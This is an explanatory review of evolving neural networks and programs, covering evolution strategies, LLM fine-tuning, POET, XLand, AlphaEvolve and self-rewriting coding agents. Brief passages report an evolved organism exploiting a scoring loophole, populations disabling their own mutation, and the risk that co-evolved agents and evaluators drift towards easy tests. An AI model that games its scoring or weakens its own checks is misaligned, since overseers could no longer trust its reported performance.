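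He then started a population of 100 with a deliberately poor copier. Every organism had the same amount of computation, which it used first to train itself and then to produce offspring. After 16 generations, the share of exact copies among an organism's offspring had risen from 5.5 percent to 92 percent. Two mutations accounted for the improvement, one that enlarged the network and another that made it learn faster.

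The scoring in an earlier run had a loophole because Hintze chose parents by how little computation they used to copy themselves, instead of giving each organism a fixed amount. A mutant with damaged settings used very little computation because it hardly trained its network. In generation 17 it filled 99 of the 100 places for parents. Its offspring could not reproduce, and the population died out in the next generation.

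Hintze also tested whether such organisms could evolve a skill. He added 64 letters to the genome to control a simple agent, which had to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. Selecting for success at this task produced a perfect controller after 107 steps. But the search worked about as fast when an ordinary program mutated the 64 letters, so the language model didn't make it noticeably faster.

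These experiments do not test selection alone, even though the small networks start untrained. Claude Opus 5.5, a commercial language model, wrote the first genomes, and each new network learned its genome by gradient descent. In a final experiment, Qwen3-0.6B, a small pre-trained language model, used its own output to train a new network. After two billion tokens (words or pieces of words), the new network recovered only about a third of its parent's advantage over guessing on standard benchmarks. Hintze estimates that producing a population of 100 better copies would take about four and a half years on one consumer graphics card.

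One of his experiments came closer to testing selection alone. He trained a single network to write a program that copied and mutated the network's weights, along with a controller for the block-catching task. After that, the organisms changed only by mutation and selection. He started 100 populations at each of four mutation rates. The controllers initially made 50 percent of their decisions correctly. Among organisms that could still reproduce, the average rose to only 57 to 60 percent. Most mutations that had any effect damaged the copying program, and at the highest mutation rate most populations died out.

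Twelve of the populations at that rate survived because a mutation in each one disabled the instruction that mutated the weights, which ended their evolution. Organisms with this change had no defective offspring, so they took over, and from then on every copy was exact. Natural selection also tends to lower mutation rates, but no known organism can copy itself without any errors. Hintze tried to prevent populations from turning off mutation by giving exact copies a fitness of zero, but all 80 populations he tested that way died out.

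## Evolving neural networks, learning rules and training tasks

Hintze's last populations changed only by mutation and selection, and their controllers performed little better than chance. Other researchers have evolved neural networks that play video games, walk and solve arithmetic puzzles by testing far more candidates or starting from networks already trained by gradient descent.

### Evolution as the trainer

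In 2002 Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen published NEAT, which became the best-known method for evolving small neural networks. It starts with very simple networks, and mutations change their weights and add units and connections. A new connection often lowers a network's score until selection has adjusted its weight, so NEAT groups similar networks and has them compete mainly within their group. Lehman and Stanley used NEAT to evolve the networks that steered their maze robots.

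In *Deep Neuroevolution* (2017), Felipe Such and colleagues evolved only the weights of networks with fixed wiring. Their program kept the best networks, discarded the rest and made randomly changed copies of those it kept. This method is close to selection alone, because the program never estimates which weights helped. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) describes the results as encouraging for networks with up to about four million weights.

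Evolution strategies also use the information in bad candidates. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, updated a network's weights with this formula:

*θ*′ = *θ* + *α* × (*F*₁*ε*₁ + … + *F*ₙ*ε*ₙ) / (*nσ*)

- *θ* is the list of all the network's weights, and *θ*′ is the list after the update.
- Each *ε* is a list of random numbers, one for each weight, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero.
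- *σ* sets the size of the perturbations. Candidate number *i* has the weights *θ* + *σε*ᵢ.
- *F*ᵢ is that candidate's score, and *n* is the number of candidates.
- *α* is the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move.

Suppose a network has only two weights. Raising the first by 1 would raise the score by 2, and the second has no effect. With *σ* = 0.1, three candidates might give these results, with each score measured relative to the unperturbed network:

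| Random numbers *ε* | Change in score | Contribution, *Fε*/*σ* |
|---|---|---|
| (1.0, −0.5) | +0.2 | (2.0, −1.0) |
| (−0.5, 1.5) | −0.1 | (0.5, −1.5) |
| (−1.5, −1.0) | −0.3 | (4.5, 3.0) |
| Average | | (2.33, 0.17) |

The true slope is (2, 0), so the average is a fair estimate. The two candidates that lowered the score were as useful as the one that raised it, because the formula moves the weights away from them. But every candidate also moved the second weight up or down, although that weight had no effect on the score. These errors nearly cancelled here, and they cancel more reliably with more candidates.

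This kind of evolution is unusual because it has one parent, no candidate survives, and the next parent is a blend of all the candidates. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the perturbations shrink fast enough as the number of weights grows, the average update approaches the true gradient. With such small perturbations, evolution strategies are a noisy form of gradient descent that doesn't need backpropagation. Larger perturbations make the method follow a blurred version of the fitness landscape, which can smooth over small bumps and jumps.

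### Why more weights mean more noise

Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculate the noise for the case in which the score changes at a constant rate near the current weights. They assume that the program tests perturbations in opposite pairs, +*ε* and −*ε*. With *d* weights and *N* pairs,

(expected squared error) / (squared length of the true slope) = (*d* + 1) / *N*.

This is because each perturbation has one component along the uphill direction and *d* − 1 components at right angles to it, where the score is flat. In each flat direction, one pair adds a random error typically as large as the true slope, so the squared errors add up to *d* − 1 times the square of that slope. The uphill direction adds another 2 times, because the size of the perturbation varies there too. Averaging over *N* pairs divides the total by *N*.

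The next table applies the formula to three cases. Alignment is 1 if the estimate points exactly along the true slope and 0 if the two are at right angles.

| Weights | Pairs tested | Relative squared error | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 8,192 | 0.03 | 0.98 |
| 1 million | 10,000 | 100 | 0.10 |
| 8 billion | 30 | 270 million | 0.00006 |

Kaya and Hashemi tested the 256-weight case on blocks taken from a small language model. The estimated slope aligned with the slope from backpropagation at between 0.980 and 0.984. To estimate the slope of an 8-billion-weight model equally well, a program would need about 250 billion pairs for each update. Backpropagation finds that slope with much less computation. Salimans and colleagues estimate that leaving out backpropagation saves only about two thirds of the computation per trial.

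Salimans and colleagues point out that a network with more weights is not necessarily harder to train, because the difficulty depends on how many independent directions affect the score. Duplicating every input to a simple model doubles the number of weights but leaves the problem the same, and evolution strategies solve it just as quickly once the step sizes are adjusted. In their experiments, larger networks did slightly better than smaller ones.

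### Atari games and simulated walking

Salimans and colleagues started from random weights and compared evolution strategies with reinforcement learning methods. In these methods, a network tries actions, and gradient descent adjusts its weights to make the more rewarding actions more likely.

They trained a separate network on each of 51 Atari games, using 720 processors for about an hour per game. Each network saw a billion frames. A3C, a leading reinforcement learning method, had used 320 million frames and a day of training, which took about the same amount of neural network computation. Evolution strategies scored higher on 23 games and lower on 28, and the gaps were often huge. In Kangaroo they scored 11,200 to A3C's 106, while in Breakout they scored 9.5 to A3C's 552. In Montezuma's Revenge, where a player must make a long series of correct moves before scoring at all, they scored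 zero. (A3C managed only 53.)

The speed came from running many processors at once. If every processor has the others' random seeds, it can reconstruct their perturbations, so each one needs to send only a single number, its score. A simulated human figure took 11 hours to learn to walk on 18 processor cores and 10 minutes on 1,440. In some runs the figure learned to walk sideways or backwards, which never happened with the reinforcement learning method.

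Evolution strategies usually needed more experience than the reinforcement learning methods A3C and TRPO. To match A3C's final scores on most Atari games, they used 3 to 10 times as much data. On six simpler robot tasks, they needed between 0.3 and 7.9 times as much simulated time as TRPO, with the hopping and walking robots needing the most. The method was also unreliable at first, because random changes to the usual Atari network often produced a player that made the same move whatever was on the screen. This continued until Salimans and colleagues rescaled the signals inside the network to make it respond to small differences.

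*Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* explains part of this need for data. Evolutionary algorithms keep only a candidate's final result and discard the record of what it did and when, so they cannot distinguish good moves from bad ones in the same game. Salimans and colleagues argue that this can be an advantage in long tasks. When a reward may depend on thousands of earlier actions, the noise in a simple reinforcement learning estimate grows with the number of actions, while the noise in evolution strategies depends on the number of weights, not the length of the task. That is a good argument for using evolution strategies on small networks with long-delayed rewards, but general intelligence probably needs large networks.

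### Fine-tuning language models

Qiu and colleagues used evolution strategies to fine-tune language models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, testing only 30 candidates per update. For several years researchers had assumed that these methods could not handle billions of weights. The task was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must use arithmetic to reach a target number. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50.

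Evolution strategies improved a model with 7 billion weights from 31 percent correct to 67 percent, while the best reinforcement learning run reached 55 percent. The smallest model improved from 0.1 to 14.4 percent with evolution strategies, but with reinforcement learning it reached 0.5 percent at most. When Qiu and colleagues rewarded a model for brief answers, reinforcement learning sometimes produced short strings of nonsense unless they added a penalty for drifting from the original model. Evolution strategies did not produce such nonsense even without the penalty.

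Later work suggests that the reinforcement learning baseline was weak. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) used Qiu and colleagues' code for evolution strategies but a different implementation of GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method for language models. Both groups tested two of the same models on Countdown. The table gives each group's best GRPO result.

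| Model | Group | Evolution strategies | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Qiu and colleagues | 37.3% | 14.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Abdi and colleagues | 53.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Qiu and colleagues | 16.8% | 14.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Abdi and colleagues | 15.2% | 37.6% |

GRPO did far better in Abdi and colleagues' experiments, beating evolution strategies in seven of eight comparisons across four tasks. They describe evolution strategies as within 3 to 4 percentage points of GRPO, which is true of every comparison except Llama on Countdown, where the gap was 22 points. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, found the two methods about equal on a newer model with 4 billion weights. Evolution strategies were ahead on three of four tasks after 100 updates and on all four after 300. Evolution strategies can therefore compete with reinforcement learning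 at fine-tuning, but the claim that they are clearly better has not held up.

Evolution strategies also tend to damage what the model already knew. In Abdi and colleagues' main test, accuracy on an unrelated benchmark kept falling after the Countdown score had stopped improving, and ended about 10 percent below its best. With GRPO, it stayed stable. Hoy and colleagues trained their model on four tasks in a row. Its general knowledge score fell from 77.5 to 73.8 percent with evolution strategies and rose to 78.3 percent with GRPO, but its instruction-following score rose 2.2 points with evolution strategies and fell 1.3 points with GRPO.

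Hoy and colleagues trace the forgetting to the noise. In directions that don't affect the score, the updates are a random walk, and after *T* updates with *N* candidates each, the weights should have drifted a distance of about

*α* × √(*dT*/*N*).

They used a learning rate of 0.00075, 30 candidates per update and about 4 billion weights. With these values, the formula predicts almost exactly the distances they measured.

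| Updates | Predicted drift | Measured, evolution strategies | Measured, GRPO at the same stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 87 | 87.28 | 1.00 |
| 200 | 122 | 122.76 | 1.15 |
| 300 | 150 | 149.99 | 1.65 |
| 400 | 173 | 173.00 | 1.84 |

Nearly all the movement in the weights was therefore noise, and GRPO reached similar accuracy while moving them about a hundredth as far. The model kept working because moving the weights in most directions hardly affected its answers.

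Thirty candidates can be enough for billions of weights because all these models had already learned from huge amounts of text by gradient descent. They could already do arithmetic and follow instructions. Fine-tuning had to find a small adjustment, and Qiu and colleagues suggest that relatively few independent directions matter for it. The experiments show that evolution strategies can draw out abilities that a model already nearly has, which is much easier than creating them.

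More recent work has made this kind of fine-tuning faster. Kaya and Hashemi compare each candidate with the average of the others rather than with its mirror image, so they need only one test per perturbation. On a model with 14 billion weights, accuracy on school-level maths problems rose from 71 to 79 percent in the same running time. The two versions did about equally well with the same number of tests, so the gain came from making more updates in that time.

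### Starting from random weights

Sarkar and colleagues used evolution strategies to train a language model from scratch. Ordinary evolution strategies need a separate random number for every weight of every candidate, and moving those numbers through a computer's memory takes most of the time. Their method, EGGROLL, draws one random number for each row and each column of a table of weights, then multiplies the row and column numbers to get a number for each weight. A table with 4,096 rows and columns needs 8,192 random numbers instead of about 17 million. Kaya and Hashemi calculate that this adds only about 0.1 percent to the noise for a table of that size. EGGROLL made training about a hundred times faster for models with billions of weights and large populations.

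Sarkar and colleagues trained a small six-layer model that did all its calculations in small whole numbers. Ordinary backpropagation doesn't apply directly to such a network because its error doesn't change smoothly with its weights. The model learned to predict the next character of a text, and the researchers measured its remaining uncertainty in bits. With 1,048,576 candidates per update, this uncertainty fell to 3.40 bits per character, roughly that of a choice among 11 equally likely characters. A conventional six-layer network trained by backpropagation reached 3.58 bits, or about 12 characters. With two candidates per update, the model did much worse than with larger populations.

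Training a language model from scratch with evolution strategies is an achievement. But both the evolved model and the conventional one were poor predictors, and the evolved model took about 180 times as many GPU hours. Sarkar and colleagues used the same amount of text per update for both. If they had matched computation instead, the conventional model could have been larger or trained on far more text. The result is most relevant when data is scarce and computation is plentiful.

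Qiu and colleagues improved a pre-trained model of 8 billion weights with a population of 30 candidates per update, while Sarkar and colleagues used over a million to train a tiny model from scratch. This difference in population size is the best available indication of how much gradient descent had contributed before fine-tuning began.

### How learning can guide evolution

Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan showed in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (1987) that learning by evolved creatures can make evolutionary search easier.

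In one thought experiment, a creature's brain has 20 connections, each either on or off, and only one of the 2^20 (about a million) combinations is useful. If genes fix all the connections, every creature without that combination has the same fitness, so selection can't favor those that are closer to it.

Hinton and Nowlan let a gene leave its connection open to learning. During its life, a creature tries up to 1,000 random combinations of settings for its open connections and stops if it finds the correct one. Its fitness is 1 + 19*n*/1000, where *n* is the number of tries it has left. The table shows the results for creatures whose fixed connections are all correct.

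| Connections left open | Chance of success in 1,000 tries | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1% | 1.01 |
| 15 | 3% | 1.29 |
| 10 | 62% | 7.9 |
| 5 | Nearly 100% | 19.4 |
| 0 | 100% | 20 |

Learning allows selection to favor genes that are only partly correct. A creature with ten correct genes and ten connections left open to learning would get no benefit from those genes if it couldn't learn. With learning, it usually finds the answer and so leaves more offspring. They inherit the ten correct genes but not what their parent learned, and any whose genes also set another connection correctly will find the answer sooner. Over generations, genes come to supply what the ancestors had to learn. But a creature with five open connections is almost as fit as one with none, so the selection pressure to fix the rest is weak.

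Learning helps the search less than it appears to. A thousand creatures making a thousand guesses each try a million settings in one generation, which is about the number of possible settings, so simple guessing would probably find the answer in roughly as many tries. Learning helps if a guess during life takes far fewer resources than producing a new creature, and if the creature can recognise the right setting when it tries it.

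Random guessing does not work for larger brains. In Hinton and Nowlan's starting population, each gene is wrong with probability 1/4. About three creatures in a thousand have no wrong gene among 20, but with 100 connections the share would be about one in three trillion. A better learning method can let selection work with a much wider range of starting networks. Gradient descent, for example, can improve a network whose starting weights are almost all wrong, so an outer loop of selection can compare learners that all make some progress.

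The difficulty is the amount of computation required, because testing a candidate means training it. A search with 1,000 candidates in each of 1,000 generations needs a million training runs. If each run used as much computation as AlphaStar, the total would be 10^29 FLOP, about 200 times what Grok 4's training took. Researchers therefore search with small models and short training runs, and hope that the winners also do well at a larger scale.

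*Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* proposes removing the outer evolutionary loop. In a simulation, the programmer can use reinforcement learning to train an agent, directly rewarding it for the survival and reproduction of its genes, including copies carried by its relatives. In two simple worlds, agents trained this way survived and reproduced better than those from a leading evolutionary algorithm. If the approach also works in richer worlds, a programmer could train agents to spread their genes without relying on selection.

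### Evolved architectures and learning rules

Clune notes that by 2019 an automated search had designed the network with the best score on ImageNet, a heavily studied image-recognition benchmark. Google researchers have used evolution to search for several parts of a learning system. In *The Evolved Transformer* (2019), David So and colleagues looked for improvements to the transformer, the type of network behind most language models. In *AutoML-Zero* (2020), Esteban Real and colleagues tried to evolve whole learning algorithms. In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023), Xiangning Chen and colleagues evolved Lion, a rule that turns gradients into weight changes.

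| Search | What evolution varied | What people supplied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved Transformer | The choice and arrangement of the network's parts | The original transformer as a starting point, training by gradient descent, and a translation task | Somewhat better translation from a network of the same size |
| AutoML-Zero | Short programs built from mathematical operations | The operations, small image-recognition tasks, and a division of each program into setting up, predicting and learning | Small neural networks that learn by gradient descent |
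| Lion | The update rule | AdamW, an existing rule, as a starting point, and a final clean-up by hand | A simpler rule that stores one running average per weight where AdamW stores two |

AutoML-Zero comes closest to evolving the ability to learn, because its programs started empty. Strikingly, selection arrived at gradient descent, the method people had already chosen. But the three-part form required every program to make predictions and then adjust itself, and the operations included ready-made ones for handling whole tables of numbers. The tasks were also tiny compared with what a modern network learns.

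The searches that began with a human design found modest improvements that stayed close to that design. Human designs remain common, even among researchers who work on evolutionary search. For example, Sarkar and colleagues combined EGGROLL with Adam, an update rule that two researchers published in 2014, to fine-tune a compressed language model in 2025.

### Clune's AI-generating algorithms

Clune wants to automate all of these searches at once. He contrasts two routes to general AI. On the "manual" route, researchers discover the building blocks of intelligence separately, such as memory, attention and planning, and then somebody has to combine them. He lists dozens of candidates and doubts that small teams that publish a few papers a year could assemble hundreds of interacting parts. His alternative is an AI-generating algorithm, which would learn as much of the design as possible. It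 has three parts, which he calls pillars:

- searching for network architectures
- searching for the learning algorithms themselves
- generating the environments in which the systems learn.

Clune's main evidence comes from the history of AI. In computer vision, researchers first wrote programs by hand, then designed visual features by hand and let a program learn how to use them, and from about 2012 let networks learn everything. The fully learned systems worked better. Clune expects the same to happen to the design of learning systems. Like Moravec, he cites human evolution as proof that the approach can work, though he concedes that it used "unfathomable amounts of computation". He thinks his route is more likely to reach general AI first but has little confidence in that prediction.

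Language models fit neither route well. Their developers trained a fairly simple human-designed architecture on enormous amounts of text, without having to combine hundreds of separate building blocks and without automating the search for architectures and learning rules. Their success supports Clune's view that simple methods that can use more computation tend to work best, but weakens his claim that avoiding the manual route requires an AI-generating algorithm.

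### POET and its obstacle courses

Clune considers generating environments the hardest and least studied of the three pillars. He and his colleagues took a first step with POET, which Rui Wang, Lehman, Clune and Stanley described in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer* (2019). A neural network controls a two-legged walker in a flat, side-on world, and the program evolves obstacle courses along with the walkers:

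1. The program starts with one easy course and one walker.
2. Evolution strategies train each walker on its own course.
3. From time to time, the program makes altered copies of courses, with wider gaps, higher stumps or rougher ground. It keeps those that are neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers and favours those that differ most from earlier courses.
4. The program also tries walkers on each other's courses. If a visitor does better than the resident, a copy of the visitor takes over.

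The transfers let a walker learn a skill on one course and use it on another, much as Picbreeder's picture of a car descended from a picture of a face. Wang and colleagues then used evolution strategies to train new walkers directly on some of the hardest courses that POET had solved, but these walkers got stuck. Training walkers on a series of gradually harder courses that led to the same target also failed for the hardest ones.

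POET's results are good evidence that a varied set of tasks can lead to skills that direct training misses. However, the comparison is biased towards POET, because the courses came from POET's own run and nobody chose courses that direct training could solve and POET could not. POET's world also has little room for intelligence, because a handful of numbers describes each course, the walker's body stays the same, and the only problem is to move forward without falling over.

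### DeepMind's XLand

DeepMind's Open-Ended Learning Team introduced XLand, a much richer set of tasks, in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021). An agent moves through a three-dimensional world of ramps, platforms and objects, often with other players, and receives a goal such as holding a certain object or staying out of an opponent's sight. A program generates enormous numbers of these worlds and goals.

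The agents learned their skills through reinforcement learning, which trained their networks by gradient descent. Selection steered this training by acting on a small population of agents that trained at the same time. When one agent fell behind, the program replaced it with a copy of a better one and changed some of the copy's settings, including those that determined which tasks it would get. Another filter removed tasks that were too easy or too hard to teach the agent anything.

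The trained agents could play games that the researchers had kept out of training, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag. They often experimented, moving objects around until they reached a state that met the goal. The agents were more general than Salimans and colleagues' Atari networks, each of which played a single game.

Their successor, from *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), was trained to improve over several attempts at the same unfamiliar task. It remembers its earlier attempts and can work out hidden rules from them about as quickly as a person, without any change to its weights. It has learned how to learn, which is the second of Clune's pillars. But it acquired this ability through reinforcement learning, and selection was mainly limited to choosing its training tasks.

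These are the most general agents this line of work has produced, but they are general only within XLand. Every task shares the same physics, basic actions and few kinds of object. The generator can recombine what its programmers put in but cannot add anything new, such as writing, numbers or materials for making tools. Training on more of these tasks would make agents better at XLand, but none would reward them for learning to read or do arithmetic.

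## Evolution guided by language models

Unlike XLand's generator, a language model trained on human writing and code can generate changes that nobody listed in advance. In *Evolution through Large Models* (2022), Lehman, Stanley and colleagues replaced random mutation with a model trained on code, and many systems now evolve programs this way.

### How the loop works

The best-known of these systems is AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind. As Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, explain, the user supplies a starting program, which can be very crude, and marks the parts that may change. The user also writes a scorer, a second program that runs each candidate and returns one or more numbers. The search then repeats five steps:

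1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier programs, along with a few others as inspiration.
2. It puts these programs and their scores into a prompt, with any background the user has supplied, such as equations or research papers.
3. A language model reads the prompt and proposes changes to the parent.
4. The scorer runs the changed program. It can begin with easy tests and go on to harder ones only if the program does well, which saves computation.
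5. The new program and its score go into the archive.

An archive that kept only the highest scorers could soon fill with near copies of one program. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes two ways to prevent this. The search can run several separate populations, called islands. It can also sort programs by features such as length and complexity, so that a short program stays in the archive even if a long one scores higher.

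One standard test problem is to fit 26 non-overlapping circles in a square with sides of length 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The scorer only has to check that the circles fit and then add up their radii. A five-by-five grid of circles with radius 0.1, plus a small circle in one of the gaps, scores 2.541, while AlphaEvolve reached 2.636.

### Informed guesses instead of random edits

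A language model's edits rarely break a program, whereas random edits usually do. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, recorded 121 runs of four systems similar to AlphaEvolve. They took 36 prompts that had led to a new best program and sent each to a model ten more times. Typically, all ten new programs ran. None was identical to the original best program, but they recovered about 76 percent of its score.

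The model can also take the program's purpose into account. If the prompt mentions circle packing, the model can use what it has learned about geometry and other people's solutions. Pelleriti and colleagues sorted the edits in their runs into nine types, and the type most likely to raise a score was bringing in an outside software library. The odds of an improvement were 3.6 times as high for these edits as for the rest. This figure is rough, because there were only 104 such edits and the automatic labels were unreliable for this type. The edits are still a good example of what the model contributes, since people wrote the libraries and the model had learned how to use them before the search began.

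Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, point out that variation by a language model explores less than random mutation does, because the model is given the parent programs and their scores and tries to improve on them. Random mutation can in principle reach any program, while a language model is much more likely to propose something that resembles its training data.

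### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

FunSearch, which Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023, was the first of these systems to make a notable mathematical discovery. The discovery was a cap set, which is a selection of points with no three in a line. The points here have eight coordinates, each 0, 1 or 2, so there are 6,561 to choose from. The largest cap set previously known had 496 points, and FunSearch found one with 512. A fixed program went through the points in order of priority and added each one that kept the set valid. Evolution changed only the short function that set the priorities.

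Novikov and colleagues compare the two systems:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What it evolves | One Python function of up to 10 to 20 lines | Whole files of up to hundreds of lines, in any language |
| Proposals from the model | Millions | Thousands |
| Time to test one candidate | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many processors at once |
| Effect of using a better model | None | Better results |

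AlphaEvolve's most famous result is a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices, or square tables of numbers. The schoolbook method takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found how to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8. Treating a 4-by-4 matrix as a 2-by-2 arrangement of smaller ones and using his method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 and also works for complex numbers. The same method works on larger matrices if they are divided into blocks within blocks, and the saving then applies at each level. Matrices with 4,096 rows and columns have six levels, so the method takes about 12 percent fewer multiplications than Strassen's.

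Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution for about 75 percent of them and improved on it for about 20 percent. Many of the matched solutions may already be the best possible.

Google has put some of the evolved programs to use. The company's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), reports that a new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovers an average of 0.7 percent of Google's worldwide computing resources. Another program made one of the calculations in Gemini, Google's language model, 23 percent faster and shortened Gemini's training by 1 percent. These are the company's own figures. Gemini models also wrote AlphaEvolve's proposals, so AI sped up its own development, though only slightly. Halving the training time would take about 70 successive 1 percent reductions.

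### Later systems and new problems

AlphaEvolve is not open to everyone, but several groups have built open versions. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports matching or beating AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. *ImprovEvolve* (2026) adds basin-hopping, an older method that alternates random jumps with local improvement. After light human adjustments, it matched or beat commercial solvers on problems such as packing hexagons. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) applies the approach to finding tables of zeros and ones that contain as many ones as possible without forming certain patterns.

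In theoretical computer science, *AI as a research partner* (Nagda, Thakurta and Raghavan, 2025) used AlphaEvolve to find structures that strengthen proofs about how hard it is to solve some problems even approximately.

The ARC-AGI puzzles are closer to a test of general intelligence. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. In December 2024 the programmer Jeremy Berman had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write programs for each puzzle, scored them on the example pairs, and had the model revise the best ones. He reported a score of 53.6 percent on the first version of the benchmark, a record for publicly available models at the time. In September 2025 he used Grok 4 to evolve plain English instructions instead of programs, and reported scores of 79.6 percent on the first version and 29.4 percent on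 the harder second version.

The example pairs let Berman score attempts at every puzzle, but most new problems don't come with a way to score attempts. His search also started over with each puzzle, so solving one did not make the system better at the next. Newer models have scored higher than his system on the first version of the benchmark without using his evolutionary loop. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5 percent on it in July 2026, according to the ARC Prize Foundation.

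### Agents that rewrite their own code

A coding agent consists of a language model and the ordinary software around it, such as prompts, tools for editing files and rules for when to try again. That software is code, so a coding agent can edit it. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a "Gödel machine" that would rewrite itself whenever it could prove that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are infeasible for practical programs. In 2025 Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced the Darwin Gödel Machine, which tests each change instead.

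The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of agents, picks one, has it modify its own code, and tests the result on programming tasks. The success rate on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20 to 50 percent. The changes to the agents included better editing tools and a procedure for making several attempts and choosing among them.

OpenAI stopped using the Verified version of this benchmark in February 2026. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training and that many of the hardest problems had faulty tests. These flaws make the 50 percent score hard to interpret as a level of ability. They cast less doubt on the rise, because the same language model was used for both scores.

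The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that agents that program well are also good at improving themselves. That is plausible when the task is programming, but an agent that gets better at grading essays, for example, would not become better at editing its own code. *Hyperagents* (2026) therefore combines the agent that does the task and the agent that makes the changes into one editable program, so the system can also revise how it makes changes.

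*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (Yu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) used a similar arrangement to design optimizers, programs that search for the lowest point of a mathematical function. In each round, a "hyper agent" looks at earlier attempts and edits the instructions for a second agent, and it can also edit its own. The second agent then edits the optimizer's code. The score, where 1 means that an optimizer always finds the lowest point, rose from 0.877 at the start to 0.971 in round 63, after the hyper agent had instructed itself to look for really new designs.

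In the final test, the evolved optimizer scored 0.967, a clear improvement on the best existing method's 0.894. Yu and colleagues describe this as a gain of 121.7 percent, but they measure both scores from 0.834, the score of the worst method in the comparison. The evolved optimizer was 0.133 above that, and the best existing method was 0.060 above it.

The system's ideas were also less new than its design. In round 4, the hyper agent ordered a replacement for the original optimizer, and the result resembled SHADE, a method from 2013. In round 63, its directions included adding local search and combining it with other known optimizers. The system found a good way to combine methods that its language model's training data very likely covered.

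Both of Yu and colleagues' self-modifying agents used DeepSeek-V4-Pro throughout, and neither could change the rule for choosing parents. The agents rewrote instructions and code, so they could make better use of what the model knew but could not make the model itself more capable. Some related methods do retrain the model on the problem during the search, but by gradient descent rather than evolution.

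The scorer usually stays fixed as well. *VeriEvolve* (2026) cites an exception, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which evolves agents together with their evaluators. This approach still needs some standard for judging the evaluators, or the agents and evaluators could drift together towards easy tests.

### How much selection contributes

If the model makes good guesses, simply asking it many times and keeping the best answer might work as well as evolution. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested this on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. They compared ShinkaEvolve, an open system similar to AlphaEvolve, with two simpler methods:

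- **Independent samples:** The model writes many programs without seeing any of the others.
- **Random parents:** The model writes a batch of programs, then writes another batch after seeing a random selection of those that ran, whatever their scores.

Each method could spend $20 per problem on Gemini 2.5 models. The table shows five of the nine problems.

| Problem | Better result | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent samples | Random parents |
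|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing 26 circles | Higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Placing points to avoid small triangles | Higher | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Sums and differences of sets | Higher | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| An uncertainty inequality | Lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Spheres that can touch a central one in 11 dimensions | Higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

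Independent samples matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems. Search with randomly chosen parents did so on six, and it matched or beat AlphaEvolve on four. On the sphere problem, AlphaEvolve was far ahead of the other methods. It used more expert knowledge and probably a much larger budget, so the comparison doesn't show how much of its lead came from selection.

The random-parents method still has variation and inheritance, but a program's score doesn't affect its chance of having descendants and is used only to pick the winner at the end. The method's success suggests that, on many of these problems, breeding from the best programs adds little to sampling from a good model. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem because of the expense, so another run could have reversed individual results. They got similar results on programming contests, where both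 simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten problems.

How people set up the problem mattered more than the search method. The default prompt for circle packing contains expert hints, such as putting larger circles near the centre. ShinkaEvolve reached its published result in all three runs with those hints, but in only one of three with a minimal prompt. On the uncertainty inequality, search had improved the best bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem to allow a wider class of solutions, which let all three methods reach 0.3482, a gain about 20 times as large.

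Pelleriti and colleagues' records show why choosing the best programs as parents may contribute so little. In a typical run, only six edits separated the final program from the starting one on a mathematical problem, and only four in programming contests. In Avida, the lineage that led to EQU included 111 mutated generations. Most of the 100 rounds in each run went into branches that did not lead to the final program. About 30 percent of the lines the models added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same lineage.

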